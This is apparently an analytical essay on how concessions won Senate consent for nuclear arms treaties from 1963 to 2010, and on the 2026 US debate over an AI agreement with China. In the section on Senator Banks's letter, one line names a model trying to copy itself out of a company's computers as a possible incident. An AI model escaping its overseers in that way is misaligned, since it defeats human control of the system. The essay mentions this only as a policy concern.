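The Pentagon's attachment to cruise missiles was also an obstacle. Kissinger complained that the United States had started the programme as a bargaining chip and was "becoming enamored" of it. In January 1976, while Kissinger was in Moscow presenting a Pentagon-approved plan to limit cruise missiles on surface ships, Ford asked Admiral James Holloway, the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs, how many the Navy wanted on each ship. Holloway said the Navy had no such programme. Ford said he was "dumbfounded" and then, according to his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, stormed out of the meeting. Brezhnev rejected the last American proposal in March, and the talks stalled until after the election.

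The Jackson amendment contributed to this stalemate but does not deserve most of the blame. The two weapons would have caused trouble in any treaty, and Ford was facing a difficult election with conservatives already unhappy about détente. But because of the rule, everyone had come to judge a treaty by whether its totals matched, which made it hard to agree on a rough trade of one weapon for the other.

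### SALT II

After the deep cuts proposal failed, Vance and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, went back to the Vladivostok numbers. By September 1977 they had agreed on most of a treaty's structure, including separate limits on MIRVed missiles within the overall total. Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979.

| Limit for each side | Vladivostok, 1974 | Vance and Gromyko, 1977 | SALT II, 1979 |
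|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles and bombers | 2,400 | 2,160 (US proposal) or 2,250 (Soviet proposal) | 2,400, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981 |
| Missiles with MIRVs plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | No such limit | 1,320 | 1,320 |
| Missiles with MIRVs | 1,320 | 1,200 to 1,250 | 1,200 |
| ICBMs with MIRVs | No such limit | 820 | 820 |

According to the figures the two governments exchanged at the signing, the United States had 2,283 missiles and bombers and the Soviet Union had 2,504. To reach 2,250, the Soviet Union would have to give up 254 and the United States 33, which it could take from bombers already in storage. By this measure, the equality rule had finally led the Soviet Union to agree to cut about a tenth of its launchers, almost eight times the American reduction.

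The SALT II treaty did not count the Soviet Backfire bomber toward its limits, but Brezhnev gave a separate assurance that the Soviet Union would not raise production above 30 aircraft a year. The treaty restricted Soviet heavy missiles only by limiting the warheads on each. The Soviet Union kept its 308 launchers for these missiles, and the treaty barred the United States from building any.

That exception came from instructions Nixon approved in May 1973. The Chiefs had wanted each side to have the right to 313 heavy missiles, even though the United States had none. Nixon's instructions let the Soviet Union keep its 313 and gave the United States no matching right. Clements and Moorer protested that the Soviets could build an enormous lead in throw weight, but Kissinger went ahead.

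### What the Joint Chiefs asked for in 1979

The Joint Chiefs had felt shut out of the negotiations since 1977, and that June they had also lost the B-1 bomber. In October 1977 they told Carter that the Vance–Gromyko terms could lead to a workable treaty, but that they might find it hard to support before Congress unless he promised to modernize American forces. They were especially anxious about the MX missile.

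Their final judgment was in a memorandum to Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defense, before the signing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1979) called SALT II "a modest but useful framework" that would let the United States recover strategic parity. They did not claim that it would preserve parity, since they expected the Soviet Union to pull ahead in the early 1980s with or without a treaty. They regretted the failure to cut the heavy missiles or to count the Backfire. And they set conditions:

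- Soviet agreement to fixed limits of 4, 10 and 6 warheads on the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, and access to uncoded data from Soviet missile tests, without which the United States could not check those limits
- a declaration by the president that the treaty allowed the MX to move among multiple shelters
- assurance that temporary limits on cruise missiles would not become a precedent
- freedom to share cruise missile technology with allies

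The Chiefs also disagreed with some of the treaty's opponents, who hoped that a Senate rejection would "shock" the public into paying for more weapons. They preferred to approve the treaty and describe it soberly, so that Americans would not become complacent.

The Chiefs asked Brown to send the memorandum to Carter. He apparently decided not to, and his office told the White House staff "not to worry" because he was handling it himself. In 1972 Laird had taken the Chiefs' demands to reporters and threatened to withdraw his support. Brown kept a similar list private, but the Chiefs repeated their qualified endorsement to the Senate in July.

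### More weapons as the price of a treaty

In early June, before he left for Vienna, Carter approved full development of the MX, one of the concessions he made to win support for the treaty. The Chiefs had been asking for the missile for years, and it was the most direct response to the threat to Minuteman, which the treaty had not removed. The treaty allowed each side one new type of ICBM, and the administration made sure that the MX could be the American one.

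In the hearings that summer, both sides argued that defence spending had to rise, as the quotations in *SALT II: The Basic Arguments* show. The Heritage Foundation, which published the digest, opposed the treaty. Leslie Gelb of the State Department predicted that spending on strategic nuclear forces would rise by 20 to 40 percent with a treaty and by 50 to 60 percent without one. On 23 July Brown told the Armed Services Committee that American strategic forces would cost about $50 billion from fiscal 1980 to fiscal 1985 under SALT II, and that matching an unlimited Soviet build-up would cost $10 billion to $30 billion more. John Lehman, a critic who had worked in the arms control agency under Ford, replied that the United States could restore the programmes Carter had cut and still keep defence below 6 percent of national output.

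Brown claimed much less than the $15 billion a year that Nixon had claimed in 1972. His figure was more believable, but it gave senators who wanted lower budgets little reason to fight for the treaty.

The decisive bargaining over SALT II concerned the whole defence budget. Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, said he could not support the treaty unless Carter increased defence spending by 4 or 5 percent a year above inflation. Kissinger, by then out of office, told the Foreign Relations Committee much the same. In December 1979 Carter announced a five-year plan with real growth averaging more than 4.5 percent. The Chiefs had asked for particular weapons in 1972, but this time the demand was for more spending on the armed forces in general, and it came from senators whose votes Carter needed to reach two-thirds.

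### Why equal totals did not satisfy Jackson

Jackson opposed the SALT II treaty and, a few days before the signing, compared Carter's policy to the appeasement of the 1930s. Yet the treaty met the test of equal combined totals that he had explained to the Senate in 1972.

Jackson objected to the heavy missiles and the Backfire, and the amendment's wording gave him a case. It asked for limits no lower than the Soviet ones, and the treaty allowed the Soviet Union 308 heavy launchers and the United States none. Senator Hansen had read the rule in much the same way in 1972. Jackson had also complained about Soviet throw weight since the week of the Moscow summit, so he had not invented the issue to defeat Carter. But he had chosen to write a rule about limits in general, and had told the Senate that it meant totals. Carter's negotiators delivered equal totals, and Jackson still did not support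 the treaty.

The public had also come to remember the amendment as stronger than it was. The narrator of *The United States and SALT* (1979), a programme in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, tells viewers that Jackson's amendment "required" the next treaty to be equal, though Congress had only requested it.

Other opponents' objections had less to do with equal numbers. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate SALT I, said that the treaty limited the wrong things and that its ceilings were "so high as to have nothing to do with effective arms control". General Rowny, Jackson's choice for the delegation, told the Foreign Relations Committee in July that the treaty did not slow the Soviet build-up and that the United States would lose parity. He wanted Carter to renegotiate it because he thought the Soviets needed it more. Nitze and Rowny were right that equal ceilings did little to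 protect Minuteman. But their remedy assumed that Brezhnev would accept deeper cuts after rejecting them in 1977, and they offered little evidence for this beyond a belief in firmness.

### The treaty is set aside

The Foreign Relations Committee approved the SALT II treaty in November 1979 by 9 votes to 6, a weak result for an agreement that needed 67 votes if all senators voted. In December ten members of the Armed Services Committee, including Jackson, endorsed a report calling the treaty contrary to the national interest. The other seven members took no position. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan at the end of the month, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate on the treaty.

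The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan kept the SALT II treaty from reaching a vote, but it probably did not deprive Carter of a victory. Rearden and Foulks judge that the treaty's fate was uncertain from the moment he signed it, and that the invasion may have spared him an outright defeat or amendments that would have reopened the negotiations. They add that the Joint Chiefs did not find his decision to delay the vote unwelcome or altogether surprising.

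Carter kept the MX and the larger defence budgets. The Soviet Union kept the 254 launchers that it would have had to give up.

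## The price of consent for three other treaties: 1963, 1999 and 2010

The Senate never voted on SALT II, so nobody can say whether the MX missile and larger defence budgets would have secured the treaty's approval. It voted on three other nuclear treaties that came with similar concessions. It approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963 and New START, a treaty with Russia on long-range weapons, in 2010. It rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, although President Bill Clinton had offered safeguards that even a leading opponent accepted.

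### The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963

On 5 August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in Moscow that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It permitted underground tests as long as their radioactive debris stayed inside the testing country. The negotiators had first discussed a ban on all tests but could not agree on how to check for underground ones.

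The Joint Chiefs were in a strong position to block the treaty, and they had opposed test bans for two years. In June General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force told senators that the United States needed testing to keep its military superiority. On 16 July the Chiefs approved a paper stating that only "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could justify even a limited ban. But on 12 August they endorsed the treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff history of the period says it is hard to name another case of "such an abrupt about-face."

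President John F. Kennedy had met the Chiefs on 24 July and asked them to consider more than military factors. They also questioned the CIA director, the heads of the weapons laboratories and other officials about possible Soviet cheating, and most of the answers reassured them. General Maxwell Taylor, their chairman, then gave them a draft endorsement with four conditions, which they called safeguards:

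- "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep scientists
- facilities ready for a prompt return to atmospheric testing
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work

The Chiefs said they feared that the treaty would create "euphoria" and that the country would lower its guard. Their successors' assurances of 1972 addressed many of the same issues.

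Because Taylor wrote the draft, the safeguards look more like the chairman's way of persuading reluctant officers than a demand from them. But Senators Hubert Humphrey and Thomas Dodd, who wanted a treaty, had already proposed in May that the test sites be kept "in a state of constant readiness." Taylor later called the endorsement the greatest "diplomatic" triumph of his career. LeMay denied that anyone had pressured him. He testified that the Chiefs had found "a net disadvantage" on military and technical grounds, and that other considerations had decided the matter for him.

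Senators wanted the president's word as well. Mike Mansfield, the majority leader, and Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, saw Kennedy on 9 September. The next day he sent them eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances", which Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, sets out in full. Four of them restated the Chiefs' safeguards. In the others he promised that:

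- the treaty would not limit the use of nuclear weapons in war
- it would not amount to recognition of East Germany
- the United States would act if anyone used Cuba to get around the treaty
- work on nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes would continue

John Stennis, whose subcommittee had been holding hearings on the subject for a year, had already said in a speech on 6 September, printed with *Interim Report on Military and Technical Implications* (1963), that he considered the military risks unacceptable and would vote no. Another senator, speaking earlier that day, felt that the country had to some degree been "blackjacked" into approval, but he was willing to trust the assurances that Kennedy and his officials had given by then and to vote yes. A third, quoted in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, said that the president had addressed "serious concern and reservations of many of us."

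On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, with 66 needed. In his history of the safeguards in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009), Jonathan Medalia of the Congressional Research Service credits Kennedy's letter with winning over Dirksen, and Dirksen with winning over the Senate. Fifteen changed votes would have defeated the treaty, and Dirksen could conceivably have found that many, since his party held about a third of the seats.

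The United States kept the promise on underground testing for almost thirty years. In 1971 Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, told Congress that without the tests since 1963, Poseidon and Minuteman III might have been only a fraction as effective against defended targets. The 1963 concession thus helped produce the MIRVed missiles that SALT I left unrestricted. The National Security Archive concludes that the treaty helped both superpowers develop weapons because it made underground tests routine.

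The promise to stay ready for atmospheric tests did not last as well. In October 1969 the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission cut funding for this readiness and accepted that resuming tests would take longer. President Ford reduced the requirement to a "basic capability" in 1976, and Congress banned spending on it in 1993. Congress had also stopped underground tests in 1992 with a nine-month moratorium, which presidents then continued. The treaty, which had no end date, outlasted both safeguards on testing.

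### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1999

The treaty that Clinton signed in 1996 banned nuclear explosions of any size, including underground ones. The Republican majority in the Senate gave two men the power to block it. Jesse Helms of North Carolina chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and refused to act on the treaty for two years. Trent Lott of Mississippi, the majority leader, decided when the Senate would vote. *Vote Scheduled on Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (American Institute of Physics, 1999) describes this control over timing as one of the major advantages of a majority.

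Clinton had offered his concessions before the Senate could bargain for them. In August 1995, during the treaty talks, he announced six safeguards. He promised to maintain the laboratories, intelligence, monitoring research and a basic ability to resume testing. "Stockpile stewardship", a programme for judging the condition of warheads through laboratory experiments and computer simulation, would replace underground tests. If his advisers could no longer certify a warhead type critical to deterrence, he would be prepared to leave the treaty and test.

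The military accepted these terms. General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified on 6 October 1999 that the chiefs supported ratification "with the safeguards package." William Cohen, the Republican secretary of defense, also supported the treaty.

Senate Democrats then proposed making the six safeguards legally binding. Joseph Biden of Delaware argued that Clinton's statements could not bind later presidents, but conditions attached to the Senate's consent could. Helms answered, "We do not have any problems with the safeguards." The Senate adopted them without a roll call but rejected the treaty the next day.

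The safeguards did not address the opponents' objections. According to the Arms Control Association, the hearings centred on whether the United States could detect cheating and whether stewardship could keep its warheads reliable. In 1963 the Chiefs had accepted a ban on some tests because others would continue. The treaty before the Senate in 1999 banned those too, and the substitute was a stewardship programme only a few years old. Senators who thought nothing could replace testing had no reason to change their votes in return for better laboratories.

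Democrats also lost control of the timing. They had pressed for action for two years but refused when Lott offered a vote on 7 October, and Helms said he was "absolutely astonished" (*Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, Congressional Record). They then accepted a date only a few days later. Once defeat looked certain, leaders of both parties tried to postpone the vote, probably until 2001. John Warner of Virginia, who opposed the treaty as written, also fought to avoid a vote. The effort collapsed on 13 October, according to *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999), a US government news report from USIS.

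The Congressional Record shows that Lott refused Robert Byrd's request that day for fifteen minutes to speak before a procedural vote, which Lott won by 55 to 45. The treaty needed 67 votes but received 48, with 51 against and Byrd answering only "present." Four Republicans voted for it and no Democrat voted against it. Dannheisser (1999), in *Senate Rejection of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved*, notes that this was the first arms control agreement the Senate had rejected in the nuclear age.

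In *Learning from the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the arms control advocate Daryl Kimball (2009) attributes the defeat mostly to miscalculation by the treaty's supporters, senators who had not studied the issues, and partisan hostility. The party-line vote supports this political explanation, as does the finding in International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999) that Republican opponents still wanted the United States to continue its moratorium on testing. But a president can end a moratorium whenever he sees a need, while a treaty of unlimited duration is much harder to leave, so a senator could consistently support the moratorium and oppose the treaty.

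The six safeguards never took effect because they were conditions of a treaty that the Senate had rejected, but most of the measures in them continued anyway. Congress had set up the stewardship programme by law in 1993, and from fiscal 1996 to fiscal 2008 it appropriated $68.9 billion for the weapons work, on average 1.9 percent more than presidents requested. Because the laboratories kept their funding, the treaty's supporters could offer its opponents nothing they did not already have.

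### New START in 2010

Barack Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. By that December, Republicans held 42 Senate seats, more than the 34 votes needed to block a treaty. Jon Kyl of Arizona, their deputy leader, did most of the bargaining with the White House.

Kyl began making his demands before the treaty was signed. In June 2008 he and two colleagues, all three of whom had voted against the test ban in 1999, wrote to President George W. Bush about halting "the decline that is occurring in the nuclear deterrent." Medalia suggested in 2009 that senators might want new safeguards for the ageing warhead factories and for the missiles, submarines and bombers that carried the warheads. The Chiefs had not needed to ask for either in 1963, when the factories were busy and new missiles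 were arriving in large numbers. Congress had also ordered a ten-year plan for nuclear forces, under Section 1251 of the defence act for fiscal 2010, before Obama signed the treaty.

The administration's plan provided $80 billion over ten years for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which builds and maintains the warheads, and $100 billion for missiles, submarines and bombers. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which supported the treaty, Congress also made an exception for the NNSA's weapons work in September. It temporarily held nearly every other government programme to the previous year's budget, but gave the weapons work the full amount Obama had requested for the new year.

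Kyl held out for more. By December, according to The Moscow Times (2010), he had obtained a commitment of $85 billion for the warheads and their factories but still looked likely to vote no. He complained that Obama's negotiators had behaved like a customer who tells a car dealer he will not leave without a car. Van Cleave had made a similar complaint about the SALT I delegation.

The Senate wrote the bargain into its consent. Its Foreign Relations Committee had proposed ten binding conditions, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, and the final text contained fourteen. Three of them concern the price, as the U.S. Senate's *New START US Senate Resolution of Ratification* (2010) shows:

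- **Condition 9** declared the country committed to funding its nuclear weapons work at no less than the level in the ten-year plan. If Congress provided less, the president had 60 days to report how he would make up the shortfall and whether the United States should remain in the treaty.
- **Condition 11** required him to certify that he intended to modernize or replace the bombers, the land-based missiles and the missile submarines.
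- **Condition 13** required him to certify that he intended to speed up the design of a plutonium building at Los Alamos and a uranium plant in Tennessee, and then to request full funding for them.

These terms were less firm than they look. The sentence about money expressed only "the sense of the Senate", since no Senate can oblige later Congresses to appropriate anything, and a shortfall required only a report. The other two conditions concerned the president's intentions, so he could meet them without binding his successor.

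Two passages in the resolution address issues from 1972. The Senate said that the president should pace the reductions so that Russia's total never exceeded the American one by enough to endanger national security. This was weaker than Jackson's rule because it allowed some inequality. The Senate also declared that future agreements limiting American arms in any militarily significant way should be treaties, rather than agreements approved by joint resolution as Nixon's Interim Agreement had been.

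Some amendments drew nearly a third of the Senate, close to the share needed to block the treaty. Isaacs and Reif, who kept a daily account of the debate, report that Kyl's amendment on verification failed with 30 votes in favor and 63 against, and his amendment on sea-launched cruise missiles with 31 in favor and 62 against. The Council for a Livable World, an advocacy group, recalls that Obama would not let the vote slip into the next year. Republicans would hold 47 seats from January.

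On 21 December the Senate voted 67 to 28 to end debate, and the next day it approved the treaty by 71 to 26 (Hiroshima Peace Media Center, *U.S. Senate ratifies new arms reduction pact with Russia*, 2010). Thirteen Republicans voted yes, but Kyl voted no. Approval required 65 votes, so the treaty would have failed if seven of the thirteen had voted no.

Obama had therefore made his largest concession to Kyl, who opposed the treaty to the end, so it could only have won votes among Kyl's colleagues. Johnny Isakson of Georgia, one of the thirteen Republicans who voted for the treaty, gave some evidence that it did. In the Congressional Record (2010) he thanked the treaty's managers for amendments on missile defence and modernization, which he called "the two contentious points." Others, such as Richard Lugar of Indiana, had supported the treaty for months. It is unclear from the record how many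 of the thirteen would have voted no without the modernization money.

### The modernization programme without the treaty

New START expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, say this left American and Russian strategic weapons without a limit for the first time in decades. They mention a reported handshake deal in which both sides would do nothing drastic for six months while discussing a successor.

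The modernization programme is still running, but it has not gone as the Senate's conditions set out. In early 2012, little more than a year after promising to speed up the plutonium building, the Obama administration postponed its main part for at least five years, and that part was never built. In October 2026, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) reported in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* that the NNSA was trying to accelerate production of pits, the plutonium cores of warheads. They accuse it of cutting corners on safety and avoiding financial oversight to fix a problem that leading scientists say does not exist.

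Sentinel, the replacement for the land-based missiles, is also late. It cost so much more than planned that it set off a review under the Nunn–McCurdy law on cost overruns, and the Pentagon withdrew its approval for full development. The Air Force expected a new approval by the end of 2026, according to Losey (2026), *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*. Until Sentinel arrives, the United States depends on Minuteman III, which it first deployed before SALT I.

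A shortage of money does not explain the recent delays. The Arms Control Association published *U.S. Defense Spending Rises by More Than 17 Percent* (2026) the month after the treaty lapsed.

New START was only partly responsible for this programme. Medalia wrote in 2009 that design work on new missile submarines had already begun, and every part of the force was ageing, so some of it would have been replaced under any president. The treaty gave the programme a ten-year budget and the support of Democrats who might otherwise have questioned it. In 2010 officials justified the spending as a way to keep a limited arsenal reliable, but the United States is now replacing the same weapons with no agreed limit on their number.

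### Why the Senate refused one of the three

| | 1963 | 1999 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | In favour, with four safeguards | In favour, with six safeguards | In favour |
| Senate majority | President's party | Opposing party | President's party |
| Time from signature to vote | 7 weeks | 3 years | 8 months |
| Tests or weapons covered | Tests that are easy to detect | All tests, however small | Deployed weapons, with inspections |
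| Votes for and against | 80–19 | 48–51 | 71–26 |
| Votes needed | 66 | 67 | 65 |

The Chiefs supported all three treaties, so their support does not explain why the Senate approved two and rejected one. It may still be necessary for approval, but this is untested, because presidents have taken such care to get it that no major nuclear treaty has gone to a vote with the Chiefs publicly opposed.

Party control looks more important, mainly because the majority schedules the vote. In 1963 and 2010 the president's allies could choose the date, and in 2010 they held the vote in the last weeks before their majority shrank. In 1999 an opponent chose the date. But the opposing party also controlled the Senate that approved the ABM Treaty in 1972. Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee then, wanted that treaty to pass, whereas Helms, who chaired it in 1999, wanted the test ban to fail.

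The two treaties the Senate approved were also easier to verify than the one it rejected. The 1963 treaty left out the tests that were hardest to detect, and New START allowed inspectors on each side's bases. The treaty rejected in 1999 prohibited explosions too small to detect reliably. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union signed two treaties limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, and they later renegotiated the verification rules at American insistence. The Senate then approved both in 1990 by 98 to 0, with an updated list of the 1963 safeguards.

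The kind of concession may matter as much as its size. In 1963 and 2010, presidents could fund activities that the treaties still allowed, such as underground testing or new submarines. In 1999, opponents worried about losing nuclear testing itself, which the treaty banned and no amount of laboratory funding could restore.

Three cases cannot show which of these differences decided the outcome. The 1999 treaty faced an opposition majority, an unfavorable schedule and a hard verification problem, and the concession did not address the main objection. Any one of these might have been enough to defeat it. The sample is also biased because it omits bargains that failed before a vote. Leaders seldom bring a treaty to the floor if they expect to lose, as Carter's postponement of SALT II shows. The approvals are hard to interpret too, because a senator who has received a concession has a strong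 incentive to call it decisive.

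## The dispute in Washington over an AI agreement with China

As of early December 2026, no president has sent the Senate a treaty on artificial intelligence, and no binding limit on AI agreed with another country is before either house of Congress. The United States and China have agreed to hold talks and to open a channel for reporting incidents. American officials also describe a spoken understanding that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI.

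Members of Congress have taken sides on an AI agreement with China without waiting for a text. Seventeen Democratic senators want a formal agreement with a way to check compliance, while a leading Republican critic opposes anything modelled on nuclear arms control. Many in both parties want to keep China from getting the advanced chips used to train and run AI systems, and Congress is close to writing chip restrictions into law.

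### The September dialogue and incident channel

Chinese President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in late September. The White House announced the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the passage quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The next exchange was due by November.

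The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence," and Xi agreed to use the term. Most people in the field use it only for systems that far exceed human ability, so the name makes the talks sound more ambitious than they are.

The governments also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War "red telephone". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had made the channel a priority in talks with Chinese officials before the summit. The American side had proposed an alert system for incidents serious enough to threaten national security. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other. Until they settle those questions, each government can decide for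 itself whether to use the channel.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, quickly set a limit on the talks, writing that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected "a globalist scheme of control". The administration had also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI. It is willing to exchange information with Beijing, but Kratsios's statement suggests it is unlikely to accept an international body with power over American companies.

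### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to China's account of the meeting, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

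Bessent was more specific the next day in a television interview, which Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He called the understanding one of the main achievements of the trip but described it in different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

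These versions would permit very different weapons. If a human must take part in every military decision, a drone may not choose its own target. If a human need only approve the launch of a major operation, an officer could order an attack in which thousands of drones do so. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), did not find the agreement in any written statement released after the talks, so no text shows which version the leaders meant. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

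| Subject | Where the claim comes from | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | White House fact sheet, September | Any subject beyond "risks and benefits" |
| Incident channel | White House fact sheet, September | What counts as an incident and what each side must report |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks, November | What the guardrails are |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's interview, November | Which decisions, and how anyone would check |

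Even a written agreement would be hard to verify, because an outside observer cannot easily tell whether a person or a program picked a target. None of the four items requires either country to give anything up, and Trump did not need a vote in Congress for any of them.

### The Democrats who want a formal agreement

On 23 September, the day before Trump's meeting with Xi, Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and 16 other Democrats wrote to Trump. They asked him to negotiate a formal agreement with China on how the two countries develop, test and use the most advanced AI models. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development, as part of an effort to keep AI from helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

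The signers included Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, Tammy Duckworth of Illinois, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico and Maria Cantwell of Washington, who holds the seat Jackson held in 1972. *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, a release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, quotes the letter at length. The senators wanted the talks to cover standards for testing, the monitoring of models, human control of autonomous systems, and "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". They argued that whatever guardrails the two countries developed would become the standard for the rest of the world.

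The senators thought safeguards were inadequate in both countries. The United States relied on voluntary testing before companies released advanced models. China reportedly required testing and registration for some applications, but the senators did not know how consistently it applied those rules. They said Congress should not wait for Beijing and that work on American safeguards should continue during any negotiation.

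The senators cited the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union as evidence that rivals can make deals and check compliance. They asked the two governments to do the technical work and did not propose a particular method for checking an AI agreement. The nuclear precedent is more encouraging about politics than about verification, since the Interim Agreement mostly limited things that satellites could count.

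A group of House Democrats, including Sara Jacobs and Ami Bera of California, had written on 18 September to ask for a sustained dialogue on AI safety. On the day of the senators' letter, Representative Kristen McDonald Rivet of Michigan called for common rules to protect workers, consumers and security.

Seventeen senators signed Van Hollen's letter, none of them Republican. They make up well under half of the Senate's Democrats and are 50 short of the 67 votes that a treaty would need in a full Senate. But the count is a poor forecast of a treaty vote, because a senator who did not sign a letter about one summit may still support a treaty.

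### What Republican critics say about limits

Four months earlier, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, made the most detailed argument against an arms control approach in a letter to Bessent, Kratsios and three other officials. He wrote it on 13 May, while Trump's team was meeting Chinese officials. He was responding to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced abilities in cyber operations. *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026) prints the letter in full.

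Banks agreed with the Democrats about much of the danger. He wrote that it was unresolved whether people could keep powerful AI systems under control, and that companies pursuing superintelligence might create risks that current science could not address. He criticized a laissez-faire approach and asked whether the government should require companies to report incidents, such as a model trying to copy itself out of a company's computers or China stealing a model.

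He drew a very different conclusion about China. He thought the most important threshold in AI might be a system that outperforms humans at AI research, because it could rapidly build better versions of itself. "America must reach this threshold before the PRC," he wrote. He called the idea of a "grand bargain" naive. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party had a long history of breaking its commitments, and that compliance would be harder to monitor than under nuclear agreements, "which our adversaries have frequently violated anyway".

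Banks and Van Hollen therefore drew opposite lessons from the Cold War. SALT I partly supports both, because the Soviet Union stopped building new silos but also deployed the oversized SS-19. Banks has a stronger case on monitoring, because a satellite can find a large data centre but cannot show whether its computers are training a forbidden model or running a permitted one.

He did not oppose all talks. He thought it was worth asking China to adopt any policy that the United States should adopt for its own security "even if we knew the PRC may cheat".

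This test would allow measures that the United States has its own reasons to adopt, such as keeping a human in charge of a missile launch, testing models for help with biological weapons, and having companies report accidents. All of these could go into talks with China, and the test would also allow the incident channel of September. But it rules out any limit that a country would accept only in exchange for the other side's restraint, and arms control usually consists of such limits. A mutual pause fails the test, at least for anyone who shares Banks's view that the United States must reach automated AI research first.

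Van Hollen and Banks disagree mainly about which danger is worse. If an uncontrolled system could harm both countries no matter who built it, a pause that can't be perfectly verified might still be better than a race. If the greater danger is that China builds such a system first, a pause that China secretly breaks could be the worst outcome for the United States. Neither letter includes an estimate of how much cheating the United States could detect, which a serious negotiation would need from the start.

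Other Republicans have said less about limits on AI itself. Brian Mast of Florida, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, spoke on 25 June alongside another congressman. *U.S. In ‘Indefinite’ AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026), an article posted on Banks's website, summarizes their message that the countries were in an "indefinite race" and that the United States needed legislation to deny China American chips. Their description of the race as indefinite leaves no obvious time for a treaty.

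Steve Daines of Montana welcomed the September summit and called the relationship between the two countries "too big to fail". But in IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026) he warned against taking China's progress lightly. He thought the best American models were more capable than China's and that the United States had to keep its lead, but that it lagged China in putting AI to use. We can't infer from his support for friendly talks how he would vote on a limit that reduced the American lead.

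### Selling chips to China

The Democrats who want an agreement have been among the strictest senators on chip exports to China. In August 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia and AMD, the main American designers of AI chips, to sell some of their chips to China in return for a fee. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, Schumer, Warren and three other senior Democrats asked him to reverse the decision, saying that the sales "run counter to U.S. national security interests" (Warner 2025).

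That November the administration suspended the "affiliates rule", which had extended export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. Wyden, Schumer and colleagues objected in a letter, accusing Trump of trading away national security for "quick handshake 'deals'" and urging him to stop using export controls "as a bargaining chip". Van Hollen, Warren and Luján signed it, and the following September they also signed the letter on AI safety.

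Warren made both arguments on the same day. On 23 September 2026, the date of Van Hollen's letter, she and Schumer held a news conference about Xi's visit. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, accused Trump of having "negotiated away our export controls". Warren said that Congress should set the policy by law and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia should be "nowhere near the negotiating table". A White House spokesman replied that the Biden administration had let critical technology go abroad and that Trump had the most rigorous export controls in modern history.

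These positions are compatible. A senator can want China to limit its models in exchange for limits on American ones, yet refuse to offer chips as part of the trade. That refusal makes a deal harder to reach. If the United States is ahead, a pause would preserve its lead, and Chinese leaders could reasonably ask for something in return. They have objected publicly to the chip controls, so looser controls are an obvious request.

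It is hard to judge how much China would give for that relief. The most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence is the H200, a generation behind the Blackwell chips that the United States withholds. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind". H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter. Weak demand for the older chip may mean that Beijing wants independence from American chips, or that it is holding out for a better one.

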